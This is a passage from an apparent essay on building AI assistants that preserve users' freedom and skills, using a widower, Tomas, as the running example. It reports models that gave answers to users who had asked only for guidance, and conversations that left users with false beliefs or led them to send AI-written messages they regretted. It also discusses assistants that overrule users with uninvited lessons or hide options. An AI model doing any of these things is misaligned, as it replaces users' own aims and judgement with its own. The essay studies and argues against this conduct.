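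3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

By the first condition, a set containing only headstone A offers as much freedom as one containing only headstone B. Adding headstone C to both sets keeps them equal. Repeating this step shows that all pairs are equal, then all sets of three, and so on. Under the second condition, a pair offers more freedom than a single option, and adding the same new headstone to both shows that three options offer more than two, and so on, so sets can only be ranked by how many options they contain.

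Pattanaik and Xu recognised that their third condition ignores how similar the options are. A red car gives much more freedom to somebody who could otherwise travel only by train than to somebody who already has a blue car. Sen objected that counting options also ignores how good they are, so three dreadful options would offer as much freedom as three excellent ones.

David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, valued a set of options by how useful it is to someone who does not yet know what they will want. For each possible future taste, we take the value of the best option in the set, then average these values, weighted by the probability of each taste. Suppose Tomas has a 70% chance of wanting to stay at home when he is 70 and a 30% chance of wanting to travel. Getting what he wants is worth 10, and not getting it is worth 0. A plan that only lets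 him stay at home is worth 7, and one that lets him do either is worth 10. A second plan for staying at home adds nothing if it is no better than the first. So in Kreps's ranking a useless option adds no value, but an added option can never lower the value of a set.

Sen instead ranked sets by the value of the options in them. Under elementary evaluation, only the best option counts, but Sen gave credit for the others too. On his view, replacing one good option with two poor ones makes a set worse.

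Before the assistant mentioned the flat near his daughter, Tomas could live in his house without having turned anything down. Afterwards he could move, or he could stay and have his daughter know that he had said no. He now has two options instead of one, but neither is the outcome that was possible before, as Velleman says of offers in general. If Tomas valued his old situation more than either, his new set of options is worse on Sen's ranking. It can also be worse on Kreps's ranking, because it does not contain the old set. Having to justify a refusal therefore refutes only the ranking that counts options.

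Cases where an extra option weakens someone's bargaining position are also a problem only for counting options. Without the overdraft, Tomas could buy a boiler for £3,000 or go without. With it, the boiler would cost him £3,400, so he has the same number of possible outcomes but one of them is worse. The overdraft looks like a gain only if we count his ways of paying, but a capability set consists of the lives he could lead.

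How much effort a decision takes depends on how the assistant presents the options. Tomas can still do everything he could do before if he can stop after two headstones, but if he has to go through all six, he can no longer decide in ten minutes, which he may have valued. Kreps assumes that people find their best option without effort, so his ranking leaves out this loss unless we treat a quick decision and a slow one as different outcomes.

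Temptation is a harder case, because Tomas can still leave his savings alone after he sees the caravan. A defender of Kreps could reply that Tomas has lost the option of leaving them alone *without a struggle*. But if we describe options that finely, any harm can count as a lost option, and "more capability is better" becomes true by definition. The boiler case avoids this problem because anyone can check the price.

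If Tomas might give in, we can say that his capability to keep his savings has become less robust, in Robeyns's sense, because seeing the caravan has made him less likely to keep them. If he would certainly resist and only has a miserable afternoon, the simplest conclusion is that he has lost some well-being but no capability. Sen distinguished the two, so he could accept this. Designers who aim at capabilities should accept it too, and admit that this aim gives the assistant no reason to spare Tomas that afternoon.

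### Six funds for Tomas

The rankings above do not allow for the chance that a person will pick the wrong option by mistake. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power does, so it implies a best length for a list. Their derivation in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* takes four steps:

1. A list contains k options, and each would attain a different goal.
2. The person has one of these goals. The option that attains it is worth 1 to them, and each of the others is worth 0. They pick an option with a probability proportional to e^(β × its worth), where β is how reliably they pick what they want. The right option therefore has a weight of e^β and each of the other k − 1 has a weight of 1, so the chance of picking the right one is C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).
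3. This chance is the same for all k goals, so the person's power is log₂(k × C^ζ). As before, a higher ζ favours goals that a person can attain reliably.
4. A longer list raises k but lowers C. Power is highest where the two effects balance, which is where 1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1). Solving for k gives k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, k is 6.4, and the best whole number is 6:

| Options on the list | Chance of picking the intended one | Power |
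|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 3 | 79% | 0.89 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 12 | 40% | 0.95 bits |
| 24 | 24% | 0.50 bits |

An assistant that maximized channel capacity would offer as many options as possible, because that measure assumes people make no mistakes. *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024) describes a similar curve, in which the useful information in a set of options rises and then falls. That curve peaks at the number of options the researchers assume a person can evaluate, whereas Heitzig and Potham derive their peak from β and ζ, which they still have to choose or estimate.

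If Tomas chooses from six funds, he has a 40% chance of ending up with one he did not mean to choose, which seems a poor way to invest his savings. With ζ = 2, people who choose more reliably than he does face a similar problem. At the best length, the chance of picking the intended option is e^β / (2k), which approaches one half as β rises. If the assistant explained the funds well enough to raise Tomas's β from 2 to 3, he would pick the right one from six 80% of the time. But the best length would rise to 19 funds, and with 19 his chance would be 53%, slightly lower than the 60% he had with six funds before the explanation.

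The formula favours listing all six funds because it treats all six goals as equally important, and the assistant is assumed not to know which of them Tomas has. The long list makes sense under that assumption, because if the assistant picked two funds at random, the right one would be on the list only a third of the time, and Tomas would get it just 29% of the time. But the assistant can ask him when he will need the money and how he would feel if it lost a fifth of its value. Once it is more than about 68% sure that the right fund is one of a particular two, he is more likely to get it from those two than from all six.

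The formula also treats all mistakes alike. Tomas loses almost nothing if he picks one cheap fund when he meant to pick another, nearly identical one, but he loses a great deal if he locks his money away for five years when he meant to give some of it to the hospice next spring. Designers could set ζ to 4, which would shorten the list to two, but they would have to judge for themselves which decisions need the stricter setting.

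Rearranging the options can help without removing any. Suppose Tomas first chooses whether he will need the money soon, in a few years or in old age, and then chooses between two funds suited to that time. If he is equally good at telling right options from wrong ones at both steps, he has a 79% chance of choosing correctly at the first and an 88% chance at the second. His chance of getting the right fund is then 69%, compared with 60% from a single list of six.

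Heitzig and Potham also discuss which options to include when there is room for only a few. They imagine an assistant with a fixed number of buttons, each committing it to a different plan. They suggest grouping the person's possible goals so that one plan could serve each group, and providing one button per group. For Tomas, this means three funds for different purposes rather than the three with the lowest fees, which might be almost identical.

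*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which contains an earlier version of the derivation, sets the role of habit to zero, an assumption that also needs checking. If Tomas usually takes the first option on a list, the list's length hardly matters, and whoever orders it has largely made the decision for him.

### Who may shorten the list

Nobody could usefully show Tomas every fund on the market, so the assistant has to leave some out. Tomas can decide some omissions himself, for example by asking it in winter not to show him caravans. Leaving them out then follows his decision and spares him the temptation. When the assistant leaves out something he has not mentioned, it needs a defensible reason.

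Like Pettit, Velleman separates promoting a person's autonomy from respecting it. On his Kantian view, respect means acting only for reasons that we could share with the person, which does not always require offering them more options. A shortened list can be tested by whether the assistant could share its reasons for leaving options out. It could tell Tomas that it left out some funds because they would lock up his money for more than a year. Its provider would be less willing to have it say that it left out funds because they pay the company no commission, which London and Heidari would call exploitation.

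Velleman argues that hiding options from an adult for his own good is not always paternalistic. Paternalists withhold an option because they expect the person to use it unwisely, whereas Velleman would withhold it because the offer itself does harm, even to someone who always chooses well. By this standard, an assistant that hides risky funds because Tomas might panic and sell is paternalistic, but one that shows him three funds because thirty would exhaust him is not. Designers will often have both reasons, since exhausted people also choose badly.

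It is easier to check whether the assistant shows Tomas the other funds when he asks. If it does, it has not withheld them against his will. He also has more freedom with both a shortlist and a full list than with either alone, because he can choose whether to do the sorting himself. This is a real opportunity only if he knows that the other funds exist and can see them after a single request. The assistant could end its shortlist by telling him how many funds it left out and why.

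Velleman would allow doctors to withhold euthanasia even from patients who ask for it, but his reasoning does not support hiding funds that Tomas asks to see. Although he accepts that the right to refuse treatment also harms some patients by giving them an unwelcome option, he thinks we must tolerate this harm because people have a moral right not to be treated by force. He adds that if he believed people had a moral right to end their lives, he would not consider arguments about consequences against protecting that right. Tomas surely has a right to decide where to put his savings, so by Velleman's reasoning the assistant must answer him in full.

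Making the rest available on request doesn't remove every harm, because some offers do harm as soon as anyone makes them. If the assistant embarrasses Tomas by mentioning the flat in front of his daughter, it will also embarrass him by asking in front of her whether he wants to hear about flats. Velleman concludes that we must sometimes take the initiative and not mention an option at all. Here the assistant only needs to wait until it can write to Tomas privately. But a private offer can hurt too. In Velleman's example, a teacher offers extra lessons to a student who is keeping up, and so undermines the student's confidence that he can manage. The assistant might do the same to Tomas if it kept suggesting courses for people who cannot cope with money.

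Velleman doubts that any general rule could identify the people whom an offer would harm, and prefers to rely on the judgement of doctors who know their patients. An assistant's designers can't rely on such judgement to the same extent, because they know their users much less well. They would do better to let the assistant withhold unrequested offers than to let it withhold answers. It may keep quiet about the flat while Tomas is asking about the gutters, but it should tell him about the flat if he asks where he could live.

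## Advice that builds ability and advice that replaces it

A shortlist of funds suits someone who wants to choose one himself. Tomas may just want the matter settled, or he may want to understand it well enough never to ask again. When he asks his assistant where to put his savings, it can reply in at least four ways:

- **Do it for him.** The assistant picks a fund, gets his approval and moves the money.
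- **Recommend one fund.** It names a fund, and he opens the account and makes the transfer.
- **Set out choices with reasons.** It describes three funds and explains what kind of saver each would suit, and he picks one.
- **Teach him to judge funds.** It explains fees, risk and withdrawal terms, and works through examples with him until he can compare funds alone.

The table lists the probable effects on his own skill (internal capability), what he can do with the assistant's help (combined capability), and the outcome.

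| Reply | Internal capability | Combined capability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do it for him | Stays as it was | He can have his savings invested, as long as the assistant works | The money is in a suitable fund tonight |
| Recommend one fund | He learns to open an account and move money | He can invest, but cannot check the recommendation | The money is in a suitable fund this week, if he gets round to it |
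| Set out choices with reasons | He learns which questions matter in his own case | He can get whichever of three funds he prefers | Probably suitable, with some risk that he picks the wrong one |
| Teach him to judge funds | He can compare funds, including future ones | It grows slowly, but no longer depends on the assistant | The money earns nothing for some weeks |

An assistant that aimed only at functionings would invest the money for Tomas. But aiming at capabilities doesn't automatically mean choosing the lessons, because if he gives up on the second evening, he has neither the skill nor the fund. The assistant could also, for example, recommend a fund tonight and offer to explain the choice whenever he likes.

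### If the assistant were withdrawn

To find out how much of this Tomas would keep, designers can ask what he could still do if the assistant were withdrawn. The test needs a concrete list of tasks. With his savings, he might have to:

- find out which fund holds the money
- take some of it out
- notice that the fund has raised its fee
- choose another fund if this one closes

If the assistant has done everything, he may be unable to do any of these. A sheet of paper with the fund's name, a phone number and login instructions would let him find the money and take some out, without teaching him anything about investment. Lessons in comparing funds would not help him reach the money if only the assistant had the password. So giving lessons is neither necessary nor sufficient for an assistant to do well on the withdrawal test.

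The result also depends on who else can help when the assistant is unavailable, and on whether it is unavailable for an afternoon or permanently. Tomas's daughter could do some of this for him, and hardly anyone has to choose a new fund in an afternoon.

Failing the test is not always a loss. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, or to judge and act by their own values. Losing star navigation could still matter to a sailor whose GPS fails far from land, though not to a commuter.

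Designers therefore also have to ask whether Tomas wants a given ability. He plans to give money to the hospice, so he has good reason to want to be able to withdraw it without help. He may not want to compare funds himself, as long as someone competent does it.

### What people can do after the AI is gone

In several experiments that come close to the withdrawal test, participants practise with an AI system, the researchers remove it, and everybody then works alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three of these experiments, with a total of 1,222 people.

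In the first experiment, 354 Americans worked on fraction problems. One group had the language model GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve problems. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved 57%, while a control group that worked alone throughout solved 74%. The AI group also skipped 20% of these problems, while the control group skipped 11%, although there was no penalty for wrong answers.

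The true gap is probably smaller. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants could pass by copying from GPT-5. In a second experiment, with 667 people, they corrected this by selecting participants on an unaided pretest. They also gave the control group a sidebar showing solutions it had already seen, so that both groups would have a sidebar taken away. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of the problems and the control group 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, with 201 people, used reading comprehension instead. The AI group got 76% of the final questions right and the control group 89%, and the AI group skipped more of them (8% against 1%).

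The sessions took about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts a day or builds up over months. Liu and colleagues suggest two ways it could build up. People who get instant answers may come to expect tasks to take seconds, so working alone feels harder than it used to. They also get fewer chances to find out what they can do. Both would apply to Tomas, who already believes he was never any good with money.

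In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for Python. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio, and half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o. They all then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The paper gives the difference as 17%, and a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the control group. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to eleven minutes writing questions. But everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people in the control group did not.

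The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the control group had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. For someone who delegates, finding errors may be the most important skill to keep. If the assistant pays the gas bill twice, Tomas needs to notice that something is wrong, though he doesn't need to know how to set up a payment.

All these control groups spent the session practising. Without an assistant, Tomas would probably have left the fund brochures in their envelopes, so using one probably didn't deprive him of practice. Designers can therefore learn most from the experiments about users who would otherwise do the work themselves, such as students and trainees.

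People could also lose existing skills through disuse. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on whether endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera, risk losing skill after working with AI in colonoscopy. The study covered several centres but was observational. It did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so other changes in their clinics could have affected the comparison. Tomas faces a similar risk in the things he already does well. If an assistant planned his garden for three years, he might become less sure of when to sow.

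### Hints and answers

The type of help seems to matter as much as the amount. The clearest evidence comes from a school experiment that Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). They ran it in the autumn of 2023 with GPT-4, a much weaker model than today's. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils from about fifty classes at a Turkish high school took part. They had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's mathematics.

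Bastani and colleagues had one group of pupils practise with textbooks and notes, a second with an ordinary chat interface, and a third with a tutoring version. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* explains that the tutoring version drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. When the researchers took the software away, pupils who had used the ordinary version got grades 17% lower than those who had never had access to it. The tutoring version largely removed this harm, but because it combined hints with teachers' material, the study cannot separate their effects.

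Liu and colleagues' second experiment supports the same conclusion, but more weakly, because participants chose how to use GPT-5. Of those with access, the 61% who reported using it mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The 12% who reported not using it at all solved 89%, which was 12 percentage points more than the control group, even though both groups had worked alone. This suggests that the people who chose to work unaided were different to begin with, although the groups did not differ significantly on the easy pretest. The people who chose hints may have been different too.

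Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their participants' screens and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
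| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

These groups are far too small to support firm conclusions, and their members chose their own methods. The two people in the last row are still interesting, because at first they did much the same as those who had delegated everything. If their result held up in a larger study, it would mean that doing a task for somebody need not prevent them from learning it. For example, the assistant could invest Tomas's savings tonight and answer his questions about the fund next week.

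AI can also teach well when people use it to learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 participants, people who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who got no help. People who got help written by human tutors improved slightly less than the ChatGPT group, but the difference could have been due to chance.

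Whether AI advice builds ability or replaces it depends a lot on how easy it is to ask for. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which participants could request AI help only in the middle phase. They used it more when it cost them less, and those who used it did worse in the final phase, when they had no AI. Even prohibiting AI may not stop people from using it. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a quarter to a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

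A developer could not see any of this in its ordinary usage records. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if one has been learning from it and the other has let it replace practice. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025, and checked which of them entered supervised competitions that prohibit AI. The patterns were consistent with qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI alongside practice and excluding people who used it instead of practicing. These competitions work as a withdrawal test, but household finance has no equivalent.

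According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), experiments can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale, while usage data cover millions of people but mostly show how they use skills they already have. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale, and existing data could not show whether it is.

### How assistants treat the people who ask

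In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support people's control over their own lives. For each kind, one model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another scored the tested models' replies by deducting points for faults.

The average score for encouraging learning was 33.5%. Claude 4.1 Opus did best, with 62.0%, and OpenAI's best model, GPT-5, scored 42.9%. A typical reply explained the method step by step and then gave the answer, even though the imaginary users had asked for guidance without the answer. The low scores show that assistants often failed people who had said they wanted to learn, but they aren't a reason to teach someone who just wants an answer.

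Another set of tests is closer to Tomas's question. The imaginary users asked the model to make an important decision for them, said they would act on its reply, and gave reasons for not deciding themselves, such as stress. Models scored well if they left the decision to the user. The average score was 39.2%. Anthropic's models scored 59.5%, and those of xAI, Elon Musk's company, scored 17.8%. Models typically expressed hesitation and then recommended something.

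It is debatable whether that is a fault. Tomas can reject a recommendation, and if he has asked for one three times, withholding it treats his request as a sign of a problem. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people disagree about what supports agency. They had 468 people score a sample of the replies, and the agreement between each person's scores and the average of the others' was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. They present the test as a diagnostic tool and warn developers against trying to maximize the scores.

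Sharma and colleagues used software to analyse 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgments that were not their own, or with actions that did not fit their values. In each category, severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

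In one common pattern, an assistant wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, and users appeared to send them unchanged. Some regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me".

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, users approved of those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than average. Approval was also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had acted against their own values, but the software identified many of those cases because the users expressed regret.

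Few users rate anything, and each rating covered a whole conversation, so it isn't clear that users liked the disempowering parts. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may want to defer to someone else. But training an assistant on ratings would do little to discourage such exchanges. The researchers tested this with a preference model, software that predicts which replies people will prefer and whose predictions serve as scores in training. When they chose the replies it scored highest, disempowering replies became neither much more nor much less common.

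These results concern a different danger from the one in the experiments. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to people, not by what they are able to do. By this definition, Tomas would not be disempowered if the assistant chose a fund that suited his values, even if he could never have found the money without it. They recorded dependence separately, on a scale from functioning normally without the assistant to being unable to get through the day. That scale is close to the withdrawal test, though it relies on what people happen to mention in one conversation.

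### The uninvited lesson

Liu and colleagues compare a good assistant to a mentor whose student keeps asking for solutions to coding problems. Eventually the mentor stops giving solutions and talks to the student about what it means to learn. They think AI systems should likewise know when not to help.

But the student came to learn, and Tomas only asked where to put his savings. If the assistant replies with a lesson on fund fees, it replaces his aim with its own and, in a small way, overrules him for his own good. An accountant who answered questions by assigning homework would soon have no clients, and they would be right to leave even if the homework was good for them.

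The best reply is that Tomas's life plan determines which abilities matter. To stay in his house and support the hospice, he must be able to access his money and recognise a fraudulent letter, so the assistant has a reason to offer help with both. The plan does not require him to compare funds. If he had told the assistant that he never again wanted to depend on someone else for money, as he had on his wife, the same question would deserve a different answer.

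The assistant often will not know which kind of person it is dealing with. It can then ask, "Shall I suggest one, or would you like to see how to choose?" and remember the reply. Answering takes Tomas a few seconds, whereas an unwanted lesson could take all evening. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the models they tested rarely asked for missing information, averaging a score of 24.2%, but the newest ones scored between 62% and 81%.

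A person's request may also conflict with their own plan. The Turkish pupils presumably wanted to pass their exams, but many still used GPT-4 to get through the practice problems. In London and Heidari's terms, they were acting on a passing desire that conflicted with their considered values. Suppose Tomas has asked to learn about investment and then, after a long day, types "just tell me which one". The assistant could remind him of his plan and, since he made the plan and can suspend it, answer if he repeats the request. A study mode that he could switch on himself would make this happen less often.

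The reply is weaker when other people depend on the ability. Shen and Tamkin were concerned with programmers who have to check AI-written code before anyone relies on it. If a programmer at Tomas's bank would rather not learn to find errors, her choice affects her own life plan but also puts his savings at risk. Her employer can reasonably insist that she learn and can set up her assistant to help, whereas nobody has a similar claim on how Tomas spends his evenings.

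### When relying on an assistant is acceptable

A developer can include a rule about reliance in its assistant's written principles. Sharma and colleagues note that training now often includes examples generated from such documents, so a rule can influence behaviour without waiting for users' ratings. In *Combodied Agents*, a proposal for assistants that support people over long periods, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that what users retain and develop should count as a result alongside the finished task. They would let people delegate routine, low-risk, reversible tasks almost completely, but learning, health and high-stakes decisions may need explanation, gradual support or explicit consent.

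This gives sensible answers in easy cases. The assistant can order a lid for the compost bin without comment, but should not move a man's life savings without explaining what it is doing. However, risk alone is a poor guide to what people should learn. Surgery is high-stakes, but few patients want to be taught how to do it. They want to know enough to agree to it or refuse. High stakes give the assistant a reason to make sure Tomas understands what he is agreeing to and how to get out of it, but not a reason to train him as an investor. Ding and colleagues leave room for this, since they also want the division of labour to fit the person's goals.

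A rule based on the withdrawal test would let Tomas rely on the assistant for as long as he liked, provided he knew what he could not do without it, still preferred the arrangement, and kept the few abilities he needed to end it. The assistant could then manage his fund for twenty years. It might invite him once a year to take out fifty pounds without its help, to check that he could still get at the money.

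## Defaults, confirmations and reversible actions

An arrangement that lasts twenty years continues mostly by default. Tomas will seldom tell his assistant to keep managing his fund, and it will carry on because he hasn't told it to stop.

Every assistant has defaults, which determine what it does when the user says nothing, such as whether it keeps notes on past conversations or asks before paying a bill. Designers can choose a default by its outcome for most of the people who leave it alone, or by how easily each user can notice it, leave it and undo what it did. Choosing by outcome suits a functioning target, while choosing by ease of exit looks like the natural method for a capability target, since a person who can easily leave an arrangement still has the alternatives.

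Suppose the designers are deciding whether the assistant should move Tomas's spare money into a savings account each month. If most users would earn more interest that way, designers who judged by outcomes would have the assistant move it. Designers who cared about exit would ask whether he would notice the transfers, whether he could stop them in one step, and how soon he could get the money back. They would accept an instant-access account but reject one that tied up his money for a year, even at a better rate.

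### How strongly defaults hold people

Designers' choice of default matters because people don't always leave an unsuitable one as soon as they notice it. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants in all, that compared opting out with opting in. Where the choice was yes or no, pre-selecting an option raised the share of people who took it by 27 percentage points on average. Across all the data the effect was 0.68 standard deviations, but it varied a great deal. Ten of the 58 comparisons showed no significant effect, and in two, people were significantly less likely to choose an option when it was the default.

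Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three explanations for why defaults work: people may take a default as a recommendation, feel that they already have the pre-selected option, or want to avoid the effort of switching. Defaults had stronger effects in studies where either of the first two was likely to apply. Effort made no detectable difference, but the studies hardly varied how hard it was to switch, so they can't rule out that easy exits matter. Governments do vary this difficulty. For example, Chile used to let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

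People's tendency to treat defaults as recommendations matters most for an assistant. Tomas asks it for advice, so he is likely to read its defaults as advice too, even if he can opt out with one click.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust such figures. Defaults are a kind of nudge. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, following Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, defines a nudge as a way of presenting options that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding anything or much altering people's economic incentives. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues averaged 447 effects of many kinds of nudge and reported 0.43 standard deviations. But journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones, which inflates such averages. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), and the average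 fell to 0.04. For the class of nudges that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence did not settle whether there was any average effect. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average for this class was 0.23, and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the correction assumes a symmetrical spread of true effects, and so infers that many nudges backfired and went unpublished. If most nudges do a little good and a few do a lot, far fewer unpublished failures are needed to explain the same data. The blog adds that the positive effects in the corrected models still average between 0.26 and 0.44, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the positive half of any spread has a positive average. A better objection, which the statistics blog Data Colada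 also makes, is that an average over such different interventions means little, with or without a correction. The 447 effects include, for example, an experiment on portion sizes in a cafeteria.

Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for publication bias in studies of defaults alone and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, though they warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. It seems safe to say that some defaults influence a great many people, and that designers cannot tell how strong a new default's effect will be without testing it.

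Telling people about a default does not seem to weaken its effect, although the philosopher Luc Bovens suspected that nudges "work best in the dark". *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 comparisons between disclosed and undisclosed nudges, 88% of them defaults, and found that disclosure did not weaken the effect on behaviour. Nearly all the studies took place online or in a laboratory, where little was at stake. One possible reason disclosure did not weaken the effect is that many people were content with the default. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, whether people already wanted the option makes a difference, but disclosure does not. Whatever the reason, designers cannot assume that people will change a default that doesn't suit them just because it is easy to notice.

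### People who never change a setting

Workplace pensions are the standard example of how defaults affect choices. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites a study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea in which 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when the employer enrolled them automatically, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about half of employees would join under either rule, 14% would stay out under either, and the remaining 36% would follow the default.

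An easy exit seems to do nothing for that 36%. They never fill in the form, so it makes no difference to whether they have a pension in old age. A defender of choosing by exit might reply that they still had the option, like Sen's fasting man. But the fasting man would eat if he wanted to, whereas some of these employees may want the money now and never get round to the form. On Pettit's test their preference is not decisive, and on Heitzig and Potham's measure an exit they wouldn't manage to use would add little to their power.

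Designers who want a default to be easy to change should count the clicks it takes and also find out whether people who want a different setting switch to it. They could ask a sample of users who have never changed the setting what they would like it to be. If a third of them want something other than the default, changing it is harder than it looks.

Asking people to choose can also show which default to set. *The Limits of Defaults* describes an experiment in which 82% of participants agreed to donate when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when there was no default and everyone had to choose. The default of not donating had evidently kept many people from a choice they would have made if asked. A developer could likewise ask a small group of users to choose a setting, then make the most popular option the default for everyone else. The developer would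 still be choosing the default by its outcome, but users would decide which outcome is good.

In the pension case, how easily a mistake can be undone is a more useful test than how easily someone can leave the scheme, because the two possible mistakes differ in what can be recovered. An employee enrolled by mistake can stop paying in, though she may have to wait until retirement to get back what she has already paid. An employee who stayed out by mistake can join at 50, but he won't get the contributions his employer would have made in the meantime. The second mistake costs most people more, so automatic enrolment does well on this test too. It does badly for someone with expensive debts, who needs the money this year and would benefit from a prompt refund.

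Ease of exit is better used to screen defaults than to rank them. Designers can rule out any default whose effects users could no longer reverse by the time they were likely to notice them. They should choose among the rest by outcome, because some users will never change the default. If every possible default has serious effects that nobody can undo, the assistant should ask the user.

### One more question

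Asking for confirmation also has drawbacks. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham calculate how many times an assistant should ask. In their example, a person wants the assistant to do either A or B, and neither can be undone. Each time the person answers, there is a probability ε that they give the wrong answer by mistake. The assistant acts only after k matching answers, counting the original order and k − 1 confirmations. If any answer differs, the process starts again.

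In each round, the person gets what they want with probability (1 − ε)^k and the wrong thing with probability ε^k. Otherwise the round ends in a restart. Each answer also takes time, so a result is worth a little less for every step it takes, by a discount factor γ. The discounted chance of getting the right result is then:

C = γ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k))

The top line is the discounted chance of success in a single round, and the bottom line allows for the rounds that end in a restart. With an error rate of 10% and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives:

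| Confirmations | Chance that a round ends in a restart | Wrong result in the end | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 0.891 |
| 1 | 18% | 1.2% | 0.964 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.1% | 0.958 |
| 3 | 34% | under 0.1% | 0.941 |
| 6 | 52% | under 0.1% | 0.868 |

In the best design, the assistant asks for confirmation once before acting. This prevents most mistakes. A second confirmation prevents only about one more in a hundred, and it adds delay and restarts. With six confirmations, the person has less control than with none, because they must answer correctly seven times in a row and will make a mistake more than half the time.

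The best number of confirmations depends on the person's error rate and the penalty for delay. If the person makes a mistake only once in a hundred orders, the assistant should obey without asking. If they make one three times in ten, it should ask twice. It should also ask twice at the original error rate if the penalty for delay is a tenth as large. An assistant that maximized channel capacity would never ask, because that measure doesn't account for human error.

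Heitzig and Potham assume that the person answers every prompt with the same care, however many they have seen. Real users may stop reading. If Tomas approved everything unread, his confirmation would only repeat his original order, including any mistakes. He would still get the wrong result 10% of the time, and C would be 0.882, slightly worse than with no prompt. On these numbers, a single confirmation is worth having only if he reads more than about one in eight prompts. If he reads half of them, he gets the wrong result 6% of the time, five times as often as if he read them all.

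Each prompt therefore takes attention away from the others. If the assistant asks Tomas to approve buying a lid for his compost bin, he may be less likely to read the next request, which is to pay a builder £900. Designers who judge each prompt separately will nearly always find some reason to include it, so they need to judge the prompts together. They could measure how quickly users approve requests, since nobody can read a payee's name and an amount in half a second.

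If an action is reversible, Tomas can check it afterwards instead. Suppose he orders the wrong payment one time in ten and catches nine out of ten of these mistakes when he reviews the week's payments. One payment in a hundred will stay wrong. This is about as good as a confirmation that he always reads, and the assistant never interrupts him about payments that were right. The method fails if he doesn't look, or if the payment can no longer be reversed by the time he does.

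### Memory, study modes, limits and exports

Assistants already have settings that affect what their users can do, and good defaults for them differ.

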